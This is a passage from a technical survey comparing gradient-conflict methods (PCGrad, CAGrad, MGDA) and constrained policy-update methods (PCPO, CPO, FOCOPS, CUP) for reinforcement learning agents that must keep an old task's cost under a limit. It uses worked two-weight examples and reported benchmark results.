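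These conditions are narrow. In the two-weight example, the cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.63, so the first condition holds. The second fails because ξ is 1.3 and ℓ cannot exceed L, so the theorem does not cover the example, although PCGrad protects the old cost there. For a small step, the plain sum raises the reward by 1.2 and the cost by 0.2, a net gain of 1.0, compared with 0.9 for PCGrad.

The condition on step size is even more restrictive, requiring a step of at least 2/ℓ. The inequality in Yu and colleagues' proof implies that an ordinary training step of that length does not reduce the total loss. The theorem therefore shows that PCGrad does at least as well as ordinary training only when the ordinary step overshoots. These steps are at least twice as long as the first theorem allows, so no step size satisfies the conditions of both theorems. Neither theorem shows that an individual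 objective, such as a retained cost, improves over a step of realistic length.

### Learning ten and fifty robot tasks at once

The experiments supported PCGrad much more strongly than the theorems did. Yu and colleagues used Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a drawer, closing a window or inserting a peg. They tested on two benchmarks, MT10 and MT50, which have 10 and 50 of these tasks. The base algorithm was soft actor-critic, which can reuse stored experience. In each round of data collection, the arm gathered 600 samples from every task, and each update used 128 stored samples per task. PCGrad altered the gradients of both the actor and the critic.

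| Method | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network with PCGrad | all tasks | about 70 per cent |
| One shared network, ordinary training | under half | under half |
| Separate network for each task | all tasks, with about 2 million more samples | about 70 per cent, with about 15 million more samples |

PCGrad therefore needed less experience to match separate networks, which suggests that the tasks shared useful skills once they stopped interfering. But it took longer to compute, needing one day instead of 12 hours on MT10 and five days instead of three on MT50.

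Yu and colleagues also tested whether the direction or the length of PCGrad's update mattered more. Using PCGrad's direction with the original length performed worse than full PCGrad, and using its length with the original direction performed much worse. A rival method that pushes all the cosines between task gradients towards zero also did worse on MT10. They conclude that training should preserve agreement between tasks as well as remove conflict.

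They looked for the three conditions in the first 100 iterations of training on two tasks, reaching and pressing a button. Curvature stayed positive and grew. The condition on angle and length held most of the time until the PCGrad agent began to solve the second task, and less often after that. This fits their account, but learning the second task may itself have changed the gradients. They checked only whether ξ was at most 1, which is necessary but not sufficient for the curvature condition. They did not test the condition on step size.

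These 2020 results measure how well the arm performed its tasks, none of which had a cost limit. The arm also practised every task throughout training, unlike an agent that has stopped training on its old task.

### What the optimiser does to a projected update

Yu and colleagues pass the projected sum to a standard optimiser such as Adam, which can bring the conflict back by rescaling the sum, as it can after GEM's projection. Adam divides each weight's movement by a running measure of the size of that weight's past gradients. If this halves the second coordinate relative to the first, (2, 3) becomes (2, 1.5). The inner product with s is then −0.5, so a step of 0.1 raises the old cost by 0.05. PCGrad has some margin here, unlike the one-sided projection, because the second coordinate has to shrink by more than a third before the conflict returns.

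Momentum causes a different problem because Adam, by default, moves along a running average of 90 per cent the previous average and 10 per cent the new update. Suppose the average is (4, 0) when the conflict first appears, because earlier batches recorded no cost. After one PCGrad update of (2, 3), the average is (3.8, 0.3), and a step of 0.1 raises the old cost by 0.35, almost as much as with no projection. If the gradients stay the same and the rescaling is left out, the cost rises for 15 steps, by about 2.1 in total, before falling. An agent with a slack of 0.4 would break its limit on the second step.

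Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Update Mismatch*, measured how often this happens. They trained physics-informed neural networks, which learn to solve a differential equation by reducing separate losses for the equation and for its boundary and starting conditions. Before and after the optimiser processed each update, they checked whether it conflicted with any loss. With plain gradient descent, which scales every weight's update equally and doesn't use earlier gradients, a conflict-free direction always stayed conflict-free. With momentum alone, up to 86.3 per cent of steps conflicted. The table shows the percentage of steps that conflicted with at least one loss in some of their PCGrad results.

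| Equation | Adam without PCGrad | PCGrad's update before Adam | PCGrad's update after Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schrödinger, two losses | 13.2 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Schrödinger, three losses | 35.2 | 0.3 | 16.0 |
| Burgers, two losses | 22.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Burgers, three losses | 34.0 | 4.7 | 45.0 |

Across the ten settings, PCGrad's final steps conflicted less often than those of Adam alone in four, more often in four and equally often in two. This comparison is loose because each method takes its own path through weight space, so the gradients differ. On the Burgers equation, with two losses and with three, PCGrad reached a lower error than Adam alone despite conflicting more often, so a count of conflicts does not capture its whole effect. Still, anyone who wants to know whether training threatens a retained cost should compare s with the step the optimiser actually takes.

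The direct remedy is to project again after the optimiser proposes a step. Xiao and colleagues replace that step with the nearest one that conflicts with no loss. In the example, using Euclidean distance, this changes (2, 1.5) to (1.75, 1.75). They also partly adjust Adam's memory to match the corrected step. Together, these changes removed every first-order conflict and cut PCGrad's error by 20 to 86 per cent, depending on the equation. For a retained cost, the second projection needs an accurate s at every step, as the original does.

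*Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (Hattler, Liu and Thuerey, October 2026) proposes a correction that takes less computation. It starts from ConFIG, which finds a direction that conflicts with none of the gradients, for any number of objectives. Adam turns this direction into an update, and the method compares the signs of the two for each weight. Where the signs differ, it leaves the weight unchanged, and it enlarges the remaining updates to compensate. Hattler and colleagues report errors 19 to 28 per cent lower than with ConFIG and Adam alone, although the mean errors they list imply reductions of 30 to 35 per cent.

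Hattler and colleagues prove that the corrected step does not conflict with the ConFIG direction, but they do not prove that it avoids conflict with each separate objective. In the two-weight example, Adam's (2, 1.5) has the same signs as (2, 3), so the correction would skip nothing and the old cost would still rise. The correction skips only weights that move the wrong way, so it misses those that move the right way by too little. They tested it only with ConFIG and leave its use with PCGrad to future work.

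They also used a toy model to study when the optimiser's output stays free of conflict. Half of the artificial task gradients lean one way along a chosen axis and half lean the other, with random noise added to each. Further noise added to the ConFIG direction represents the optimiser's lag. Conflict-free updates became rarer as the number of objectives, the strength of the conflict or the lag increased. Each objective rules out half of all directions, so more objectives leave fewer directions that conflict with none of them. Conflict-free updates became more common as the number of parameters grew. The rise was slow without the correction but sharp with it, reaching nearly 100 per cent above roughly 200 parameters.

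The result for parameter count may not carry over to large networks. In the model's formula, the random part of each gradient gets longer as parameters are added, while the opposed part keeps a fixed length, so adding parameters also weakens the conflict. With 10,000 parameters and a conflict strength of 0.9 out of 1, the cosine between two opposed gradients averages only about −0.008. The model also leaves out Adam's separate rescaling of each weight, which turned (2, 3) into a harmful step.

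## CAGrad: protecting the worst-off objective, and the comparison with a weighted sum

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from the average of the objectives' gradients and shifts it, within a set distance, to help whichever objective gains least from the step. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2021) proposed it because PCGrad, which projects each gradient separately, can stop at many different trade-offs depending on where training starts. CAGrad is meant to reduce conflict during training but still end where the average loss is lowest.

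### The search around the average gradient

Like PCGrad, CAGrad needs a fresh estimate of s at every update. Let g₀ = (r + s)/2 be the average of the two directions. A small step along d raises the new reward in proportion to r · d and lowers the old cost in proportion to s · d. CAGrad solves

maximise min(r · d, s · d) over d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

The minimum is the gain of the worst-off objective, which is negative if the step harms it. The constraint keeps d inside a ball centred on the average gradient. The ball's radius is c times the length of that gradient, where c is normally at least 0 and below 1.

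Solved directly, this problem has one unknown per network weight. Liu and colleagues therefore use the dual problem, which has one unknown per objective. The smaller of r · d and s · d equals the lowest value of g_w · d over all mixtures g_w = w₁r + w₂s whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For a given mixture, the best step in the ball lies on its edge, in the direction of g_w from the centre. Substituting that step gives

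minimise g_w · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖g_w‖ over w, and then d = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ g_w / ‖g_w‖.

In the two-weight example, r = (4, 0) and s = (−1, 1), so their average is g₀ = (1.5, 0.5). This average conflicts with s, since s · g₀ = −1, while r · g₀ = 6. The old cost is therefore the worst-off objective, and it remains so for every c below 1. The dual puts all the weight on s, so CAGrad shifts the update from g₀ in the direction of s. The table shows the first-order effects of a step of 0.1.

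| c | Update | Change in new reward | Change in old cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain average) | (1.5, 0.5) | +0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | (1.05, 0.95) | +0.42 | +0.01 |
| 0.5 | (0.94, 1.06) | +0.38 | −0.01 |
| 0.8 | (0.61, 1.39) | +0.24 | −0.08 |

At c = 0.4 the old cost still rises, but only about a tenth as much as under the plain average. If the gradients stayed the same, an agent with a slack of 0.4 would exceed its limit on the 38th step instead of the fifth. The cost stops rising at c ≈ 0.447, which is minus the cosine similarity between s and g₀, and at c = 0.5 it falls. CAGrad maximises the improvement of the worst-off objective, but even the best update inside the ball can make that objective worse.

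The threshold depends on the angle between r and s and on their lengths, so it also changes during training, and a fixed c could protect the cost early on but fail to protect it later. If the developer recorded the cost in units ten times as large, s would shrink to (−0.1, 0.1) and the threshold would rise to 0.69. In their two main image experiments, Liu and colleagues chose the c with the best average training loss, which gave 0.4 and 0.2. That is sensible for image tasks, but it does not test whether any one objective gets worse.

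CAGrad can also reproduce GEM's one-sided projection. Liu and colleagues mention that the ball could be centred on the gradient of another main objective, but leave this to future work. If the ball is centred on r and c is set to minus the cosine between r and s (0.71 in the example), the update is (2, 2), the same as GEM's. A smaller c would let the old cost rise. To keep GEM's protection, the developer would have to recompute c at every step.

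### From plain gradient descent to MGDA

At c = 0 the ball is a single point and CAGrad becomes ordinary gradient descent on the average. As c grows without limit, the second term of the dual dominates, and CAGrad approaches the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), an older method from multi-objective optimisation that finds the shortest mixture g_w. In the example, the shortest mixture is about (0.15, 0.77), with 3/13 of the weight on r and 10/13 on s. A step of 0.1 along it raises the reward by 0.06 and lowers the cost by 0.06.

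MGDA never harms either objective to first order, so it avoids the problem that CAGrad has at c = 0.4. But it stops at Pareto-stationary points, where some mixture of the gradients is zero and no small step improves every objective. With one reward and one cost, it stops when r and s are exactly opposed, whether the cost is 10 or 40. It also stops training on the new task when the estimate of s is zero, as after a batch of episodes without accidents.

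CAGrad avoids stopping early by keeping c below 1. The ball then never contains the zero vector unless g₀ is itself zero, so every step makes some progress on the average. Suppose the gradients of the losses change at a rate of at most H and the step size α is at most 1/H. Liu and colleagues prove that

Σ ‖∇L₀(θₜ)‖² ≤ 2(L₀(θ₀) − L₀*) / (α(1 − c²)),

where L₀ is the average loss, L₀* is its lower bound, and the sum runs over all training steps. Since the total is finite, the gradient of the average must shrink towards zero. A larger c weakens the bound. The right-hand side is 1.3 times its value for plain gradient descent at c = 0.5, and 5.3 times at c = 0.9.

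The theorem shows that CAGrad reaches a point where the gradient of the average objective is zero, which for a neural network need not be a minimum. Even a minimum would not be enough for a retained cost, which can still be above its limit there, as with PCGrad.

### The 2021 robot results

Liu and colleagues tested CAGrad on MT10 and MT50, the sets of 10 and 50 simulated arm tasks that Yu and colleagues had used for PCGrad. The table gives success rates with standard errors over ten runs.

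| Method | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| One shared network, ordinary training | 0.49 ± 0.073 | 0.36 ± 0.013 |
| PCGrad | 0.72 ± 0.022 | 0.50 ± 0.017 |
| CAGrad | 0.83 ± 0.045 | 0.52 ± 0.023 |
| CAGrad, with sampled tasks | 0.82 ± 0.039 | 0.50 ± 0.016 |
| CARE, which also uses language descriptions of the tasks | 0.84 ± 0.051 | 0.54 ± 0.031 |
| Separate agent for each task | 0.90 ± 0.032 | 0.74 ± 0.041 |

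CAGrad clearly beat PCGrad on the ten tasks of MT10, but on the fifty tasks of MT50 its lead was no larger than the standard errors. A version that samples tasks computes separate gradients for only four tasks on MT10 and eight on MT50, and treats the average of the others as one more objective. It ran twice as fast as PCGrad on MT10 and five times as fast on MT50.

PCGrad's success rates here are well below those Yu and colleagues reported on the same benchmarks. Such large differences for the same method suggest that other details of the setup matter as much as the treatment of conflict.

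### Plain sums with better training

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues argued that such comparisons had used a weak baseline (*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, 2022). They trained networks on the unweighted sum of the task losses and tuned this baseline as carefully as its rivals, which included PCGrad and MGDA but not CAGrad.

On CelebA, a set of face photographs with 40 attributes to recognise, the plain sum and PCGrad both reached a test accuracy of 90.9 per cent, and MGDA reached 90.2. PCGrad took nearly three hours for each pass through the data, about 35 times as long as the plain sum, which took five minutes.

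For the robot tasks, Kurin and colleagues started from the same earlier set-up as Liu and colleagues. They enlarged the store of past experience to 4 million samples, penalised large weights in the network that chooses actions, and changed how the code put rewards on a common scale. On MT10, the plain sum then performed about as well as PCGrad and MGDA. On MT50, PCGrad's average was slightly higher, but not significantly. An MT50 run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and nine days with PCGrad. Part of the gap between 0.49 and 0.83 in the CAGrad table may therefore come from an undertuned baseline, but finding out how much would require running CAGrad in the improved set-up.

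One test by Kurin and colleagues helps assess whether gradient conflict itself hurts performance. GradDrop, another rival method, randomly deletes entries of the task gradients to reduce disagreements in sign. Kurin and colleagues built a version that deletes entries regardless of sign, and it performed about as well as the original on CelebA. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that many of these methods help by reducing overfitting, as added noise or early stopping does. On CelebA, without other protection against overfitting, the specialised methods did overfit later than the plain sum.

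### Tuned weights and the trade-off curve

Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, varied the weights. They trained models to translate from English into two languages at once, keeping the models small so that the languages would compete for capacity. They changed the share of training examples in each language, which on average has the same effect as weighting the losses. Nine shares and six learning rates gave 54 models for each pair of languages. The best of these traced the Pareto front, the curve of available trade-offs along which neither language can improve without the other getting worse.

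For English into French and Chinese, every specialised method tested, including PCGrad and MGDA, fell on the curve traced by the weighted sums. Most of these methods can be described as weighted sums whose weights change during training, and in most runs the weights hardly changed. With Romanian, which had far fewer examples, a well-chosen weighted sum beat all the specialised methods on test data in both languages.

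Computing separate gradients cut the training speed from about 12 steps a second to 5. Xin and colleagues found that the same extra computing power helped more when they used it for a larger model, which improved the whole curve.

They also showed how weak tuning can produce an apparent advantage. Researchers often try only three learning rates, each ten times the last. Shifting that grid changed the best result six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. So if the baseline's settings are poor, running ten seeds, as in the CAGrad experiments, does not capture the main source of uncertainty.

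Like Kurin and colleagues, Xin and colleagues did not test CAGrad. Xin and colleagues used only supervised tasks and left reinforcement learning open. The evidence in reinforcement learning is still mixed. *Meta-World+* (2025), a revision of the robot benchmark, found PCGrad to be one of the two best of five multi-task methods. It also found that agents succeeded more often with the benchmark's second set of reward functions, which keeps rewards on similar scales across tasks. Kurin and colleagues had used the first set, and had suggested that PCGrad's slight lead on MT50 came from evening out differences in reward scale. A success rate from 2021 therefore cannot be compared with a newer one unless both used the same reward functions.

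Searching for weights takes many training runs. *AutoScale* (2025) reports that the best of 19 sets of weights tended to give the tasks gradients of similar length, so matching gradient lengths could be a way to choose weights with fewer runs. However, balanced gradients don't show that a retained cost is under its limit.

### Trade-offs that no weighting reaches

If every objective is convex, each point on the Pareto front can be reached with some choice of weights. Neural network losses are not convex, so this result does not explain why weighted sums did so well in these experiments. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal trade-offs even in a very simple network.

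Hu and colleagues studied a network with one shared linear layer and a separate linear output for each of k tasks. If the shared layer has at least k units, the network can fit every task as well as a linear model can, and any weighting with no zero weights finds that solution. With fewer units, the tasks compete. For the cases of one unit and k − 1 units, they found that the achievable results form up to 2ᵏ⁻¹ curved surfaces, which can form a valley where two of them meet. A point in the valley may offer the best balance between tasks, but for any choice of weights, some point on the slopes has a better weighted sum.

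They found that, with one shared unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if signs can be chosen for the tasks' best linear predictors so that no two are negatively correlated. Under mild assumptions, weighted sums otherwise miss part of the front. For randomly drawn predictors, the chance of meeting this condition falls very quickly as tasks are added.

They then trained such a network on data from a robot arm to predict the torque at three of its joints. The solutions from 100,000 random weightings clustered where the network predicted one or two of the torques well, and left a large gap in the middle of the front. MGDA found balanced solutions inside that gap.

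With only two tasks, however, the sign condition always holds, because flipping one sign removes a negative correlation. In this linear model, weighted sums can therefore reach every trade-off between two objectives. Xin and colleagues' translation experiments also used two objectives. The theorem gives no reason to expect a weighted sum to fail with one reward and one retained cost, but it gives good reason to expect failure with several old costs. Hu and colleagues do not claim to refute the earlier experiments. Their results cover linear networks in which all tasks share the same inputs.

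### What changes when one objective has a limit

For an agent with a retained cost C, the weighted-sum method maximises the new reward minus λC, for a fixed weight λ. Its update direction is r + λs, which is (4 − λ, λ) in the two-weight example. This update raises C if λ is below 2 and lowers it if λ is above 2.

Constrained optimisation uses the same expression, but there λ is a Lagrange multiplier, which rises while the cost is above its limit and falls while it is below. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) points out that a fixed weight is a multiplier that is never updated. The developer chooses how heavily to weigh cost against reward, but does not directly control the resulting cost. Safe EWC, under which the arm mostly stopped completing its tasks, uses a fixed weight.

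CAGrad is also a weighted sum, but its weight changes from step to step. In the example, the update at c = 0.5 is 0.5r + 1.06s, which is equivalent to λ = 2.12. At c = 0.4, the equivalent λ is 1.89, just under the 2 needed to protect the cost. As in GEM and PCGrad, the weight depends on the gradients' lengths and the angle between them, but not on the slack. Neither side of the dispute tested a method that uses the limit.

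Even with one objective and one constraint, for some limits no fixed weight gives the best allowed solution. Ramirez and colleagues give the example of minimising cos x, for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x at or below a limit. With a limit of 0.5, the answer is x = π/6. The weighted sum cos x + λ sin x is concave on this interval, so its minimum is always at an endpoint. Any λ below 1 gives x = π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. Any λ above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is 0 but cos x is at its maximum.

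A policy that can randomise between actions removes this kind of curvature, but fixed weights still fail. Suppose an agent can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 50, or a careful one with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. If the average cost can be at most 25, the best policy takes each route half the time, for an average reward of 7. Under the weighted sum, the agent always takes the fast route if λ is below 0.12, which breaks the limit, and always takes the careful route if λ is above 0.12. At exactly 0.12 every mixture scores the same, so the agent has no reason to choose the even split.

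Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third region. They also show that adjusting the multiplier does not fully solve the problem. In the route example, λ would hover around 0.12 and the agent would switch between the always-fast and always-careful policies. Its average cost would stay within the limit, but stopping training at the wrong moment would leave a policy with a cost of 50.

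Even when a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 per cent. They tried 20 fixed weights spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest gave an average of 54 per cent or less, and the other six gave 75 or more. With an adjustable multiplier, 15 of 20 step sizes brought the average to the target. Accuracy there was 84 per cent, compared with 74 for the fixed weight that came closest. They acknowledge that a finer search might well have found a good weight. But with a retained cost, the search would have to be repeated for every new task, since the right weight depends on how that task's reward trades off against the old cost.

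The measures usually used in this dispute also don't show whether an agent stays under a cost limit. The robot studies report average success over all tasks, and the CelebA studies report average accuracy. An agent with a reward of 110 and a cost of 30 can have a better average than one with a reward of 100 and a cost of 24, but only the second stays under a limit of 25. The trade-off curves of Xin and colleagues are more useful, because a developer could pick the point with the highest reward among those under the limit. Drawing such a curve would require training dozens of agents and measuring each one's cost on the old task.

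The argument from computing time is much weaker here, though. PCGrad was slow on CelebA because it computed 40 gradients, whereas one reward and one retained cost need only two. Collecting episodes on the old task takes the most time, and a weighted sum needs those episodes too.

Three later methods for safe reinforcement learning combine conflict aversion with explicit handling of the cost limit. *Safe and Balanced* (2024) accepts that weighted sums can be competitive in general but argues that they may fall short when safety constraints are critical. It balances several rewards with a conflict-averse update and corrects for the constraints separately. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Aggregation for Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Hong and colleagues, 2024) includes the safety constraints in the problem that chooses the update, and reports that its agents satisfied them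 in every task. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies MGDA to the actions an agent tries while collecting data, not to the weight update. All three handle only costs on the task the agent is currently learning.

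## Constrained update projection: improve the reward, then return to the cost limit

Two methods from safe reinforcement learning, PCPO and CUP, take account of the cost limit, which GEM, PCGrad and CAGrad do not. They first take a step that improves the reward, ignoring the limit, then move to the nearest policy that meets it. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan et al., 2020) introduced this procedure as PCPO. *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji et al., 2022) developed CUP, a version that needs only ordinary gradients. Both methods limit the cost of the task the agent is currently learning, so they need additions to protect a retained cost.

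### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

The second step needs the cost of policies that the agent has not yet run. Both methods estimate it from episodes of the present policy, πₖ. They use the cost advantage A_C(x, a), which is the extra cost expected from taking action a in state x and following πₖ afterwards, compared with following πₖ throughout. The estimate for a new policy π, called a surrogate, is

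C(π) ≈ C(πₖ) + E[A_C(x, a)] / (1 − γ).

The states x come from πₖ and the actions a from π. The discount factor γ, just below 1, gives later costs less weight. The surrogate adds up the effects of changing one action at a time, so it misses costs that arise only when several changed actions together move the arm somewhere new, such as up against the mug. This error is small while π stays close to πₖ, so both methods limit or penalise the KL divergence between the two policies.

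### The two steps of PCPO

With A for the reward advantage and b for the cost limit, PCPO's steps are:

1. Find the policy πₖ₊½ that maximises E[A(x, a)], subject to an average KL divergence from πₖ of at most δ.
2. Find the policy πₖ₊₁ that minimises the distance D(π, πₖ₊½), subject to C(πₖ) + E[A_C(x, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ b.

D can be KL divergence or the ordinary (Euclidean) distance between the weights. Solving these problems exactly is impractical for a large network, so PCPO treats reward and cost as linear and approximates the KL divergence of a small step v by ½ vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher information matrix. The reward step is then u = √(2δ / (r · F⁻¹r)) F⁻¹r, and the complete update is

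v = u + max(0, (C − b − s · u) / (s · L⁻¹s)) L⁻¹s.

L is the identity matrix when the projection uses Euclidean distance, and F when it uses KL divergence. The numerator is the amount by which the cost would exceed its limit after the reward step. If it is zero or negative, PCPO keeps u unchanged.

CPO combines the two steps into one problem:

maximise r · v, subject to ½ vᵀFv ≤ δ and C − s · v ≤ b.

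When both constraints bind, the solution points along F⁻¹(r + νs), where the multiplier ν is just large enough to meet the cost limit. If no step meets both constraints, CPO takes the recovery step √(2δ / (s · F⁻¹s)) F⁻¹s.

The two-weight example, with r = (4, 0) and s = (−1, 1), shows how the methods differ. Let F be the identity matrix and the longest permitted step be 0.4, so the reward step is (0.4, 0). The table gives first-order changes, and slack is negative when a cost is above its limit.

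| Slack | PCPO's step | Reward | Cost | CPO's step | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.4, 0) | +1.6 | +0.4 | (0.4, 0) | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.1 | (0.25, 0.15) | +1.0 | +0.1 | (0.33, 0.23) | +1.3 | +0.1 |
| 0 | (0.2, 0.2) | +0.8 | 0 | (0.28, 0.28) | +1.1 | 0 |
| −1 | (−0.3, 0.7) | −1.2 | −1.0 | (−0.28, 0.28) | −1.1 | −0.6 |

The gradients conflict equally in every row, but PCPO does not correct for the conflict when the slack is 0.5. With no slack, its step has the same direction as the one-sided projection (2, 2). PCPO can also change a step when there is no conflict. Suppose r is (−4, 0), which agrees with s, and the cost is 1 above its limit. The reward step lowers the cost by 0.4, and the projection adds (−0.3, 0.3) to remove the remaining 0.6. PCPO and CPO therefore respond to the cost limit, not to conflict itself. PCRPO, covered in the next section, takes both into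 account.

CPO gains more reward than PCPO when the slack is 0.1 or 0, because its step is the full permitted length, while PCPO's projection shortens the step. In the last row, PCPO returns to the limit in one update and CPO does not. But PCPO's step there is nearly twice the permitted length, and the linear approximation may not be accurate for a step that long.

### Projecting a policy compared with projecting a gradient

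A gradient projection fixes the direction of an update before the step size scales it, whereas PCPO's projection depends on the length of the reward step. With a slack of 0.1, PCPO would leave a reward step of (0.08, 0) unchanged but change (0.4, 0) to (0.25, 0.15). Besides s, PCPO therefore needs the current cost, the limit and the length of the step, which GEM doesn't need.

The nearest allowed update also depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the second weight affects the agent's choice of actions more strongly than the first, so that F has 1 and 4 on its diagonal. With no slack, the KL projection of (0.4, 0) is (0.08, 0.08), compared with (0.2, 0.2) under Euclidean distance. Both leave the cost unchanged, but the KL projection mostly undoes the movement of the first weight, because moving the second would change the policy more. The reward gain is therefore 0.32 with the KL projection,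 compared with 0.8 with the Euclidean one.

Euclidean projection has a different weakness, because PCPO's reward step still uses F. With the same F and r = (1, −4), the reward step points along F⁻¹r = (1, −1), exactly opposite to s. With no slack, the projection cancels this step and training stops, although a small step along (−1, −1) would raise the reward without raising the cost. The KL version stops only when r and s themselves are exactly opposed, as they are at the best policy on the limit. In Yang and colleagues' PCPO experiments, the Euclidean version kept to the limit better, but its reward tended to fluctuate.

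In FOCOPS, "projection" means finding a policy that the network can represent, rather than returning to the cost limit. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) first solves CPO's problem over all possible policies, including those that the network cannot represent. The solution multiplies the current probability of each action by exp((A − νA_C)/τ), where τ controls how sharply the policy changes, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose two actions are equally likely and τ is 1. The first has reward and cost advantages of 1, and the second has −1 for both. The new probability of the first action is 88 per cent if ν is 0, 50 per cent if ν is 1 and 12 per cent if ν is 2. The projection then trains the network towards this ideal policy, which already takes the cost limit into account.

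### How CUP computes the two steps

CUP replaces the hard limit on KL divergence in the first step with a penalty, and adds a safety margin to the surrogate in the second:

1. Maximise E[A(x, a)] − α √E[KL(πₖ, π)].
2. Minimise D(π, πₖ₊½), subject to C(πₖ) + ((1 − γλ)/(1 − γ)) E[A_C(x, a)] + β √E[KL(πₖ, π)] ≤ b.

Both advantages come from generalised advantage estimation (GAE). A critic network predicts the future cost V(x) from each state. At step t the prediction error is δₜ = cₜ + γV(xₜ₊₁) − V(xₜ), where cₜ is the cost at that step. GAE estimates the advantage as the sum of (γλ)ʲδₜ₊ⱼ over the current and later steps. If λ is 0, the estimate uses one recorded step and relies on the critic for the rest, which keeps noise low but carries over the critic's errors. Raising λ to 1 uses all the recorded costs from step t onward, so the estimate is noisier but depends less on the critic. Earlier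 safe-learning methods, including FOCOPS, used GAE in practice, and CUP contributed a theory of cost and reward surrogates based on it.

PCPO's formula contains F⁻¹, which it approximates with a repeated calculation at every update. CUP avoids this by training the network on two ordinary losses in turn. For the first step, it can use PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to move action probabilities far from their old values. For the second, it minimises

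KL(πₖ₊½, π) + ν × (surrogate cost − b).

After each batch of episodes, the multiplier ν changes by η(C(πₖ) − b), with a floor of zero, where η is a step size.

This shortcut makes CUP respond more slowly than the formulas imply. In the linear example, with Euclidean distance, minimising the second loss for a fixed ν gives v = u + νs = (0.4 − ν, ν). Matching the exact projection at zero slack requires ν = 0.2. If ν starts at zero, η is 0.01 and the cost stays 1 above its limit, ν takes 20 updates to reach 0.2. Once ν has risen, it keeps pushing the cost down for a while after slack returns. CUP's implementation therefore resembles the adjustable penalty of Lagrangian methods more than a projection that enforces the limit at every step.

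### What the bounds guarantee

For PCPO with KL projection, starting from a policy that meets the limit, Yang and colleagues prove that

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε_C / (1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest absolute value, over all states, of the new policy's average cost advantage. The reward can fall by at most the same expression with ε_C replaced by ε_R, the matching quantity for reward. The experiments used δ = 0.0001. With γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is then 140 times ε_C, so with a cost limit of 25, an ε_C of only 0.1 would allow a cost of 39. If the old policy is already over its limit by e, the bound uses δ + e²/(2s · F⁻¹s) in place of δ and becomes weaker. This is a worst case, and typical updates should do much better, but the bound does not guarantee that the agent stays within its limit.

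CUP's theorem has a similar form. With χ for the average KL divergence between πₖ and πₖ₊½, and n for the number of states, the reward falls by at most Kαε_R√(2χ) and the cost exceeds b by at most Kβε_C√(2χ), where

K = γ(1 − λ)(1 + γλ(n − 1)) / (1 − γ)²

and CUP defines ε_R and ε_C through the critic's prediction errors. A robot arm with continuous positions has infinitely many states, so for any λ strictly between 0 and 1 the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing.

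The role of β in the theorem also appears to be wrong. β sets the safety margin in the projection, so a larger β should make the new policy safer, but the stated bound gets weaker as β grows. At β = 0, the bound would rule out any violation, even though the surrogate can underestimate the cost.

In an earlier preprint, *CUP* (February 2022), Yang, Ji and colleagues used the same initials for "Conservative Update Policy". They described the same two steps but claimed bounds tighter than CPO's by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 when γ is 0.99. The later paper's bound on the change in reward matches CPO's when λ is 0, so the preprint's claim of tighter bounds does not support CUP as later published.

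### How the methods performed

Yang and colleagues tested PCPO in 2020 on two robot tasks and two traffic tasks. In one robot task, the agent collected green apples while limiting how much red fruit it picked up. In one traffic task, it controlled traffic lights that should not stay red for more than seven seconds at a time. Only PCPO learned policies that stayed within the limit on every task. It averaged 3.5 times fewer violations than the other methods and about 15 per cent more reward.

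PCPO looked much worse in CUP's 2022 experiments. Yang and colleagues ran CUP and five other methods on simulated robots, with ten random seeds each. The table shows average reward, then average cost, over the last 500 iterations.

| Task (cost limit) | CUP | PCPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (103) | 1,744; 99 | 91; 175 | 1,030; 121 |
| Hopper (83) | 2,026; 80 | 215; 37 | 876; 77 |
| Swimmer (24.5) | 33; 23 | 38; 74 | 19; 42 |
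| Humanoid (20) | 1,067; 19.9 | 962; 49 | 327; 26 |
| Humanoid on a circle (50) | 769; 48 | 525; 51 | 238; 44 |

CUP met all five limits, whereas PCPO exceeded four, one of them only slightly. CUP also had the highest reward on every task except Swimmer, where the methods with higher rewards exceeded the limit.

CUP did less well in a June 2026 comparison. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) tested twelve methods, including their own, on nine simulated tasks, using five seeds and a cost limit of 25. CSPO adds a push towards the limit whenever the agent exceeds it, based on the shortest step back under a linear approximation. PCPO's Euclidean projection uses the same geometry. On the Ant task, CUP earned a reward of 2,840 at a cost of 26.6, compared with CSPO's 3,232 at 24.5. On a task where a simple robot must press the right buttons, CUP earned 3.6 at a cost of 30.1, and CSPO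 earned 10.2 at 24.4.

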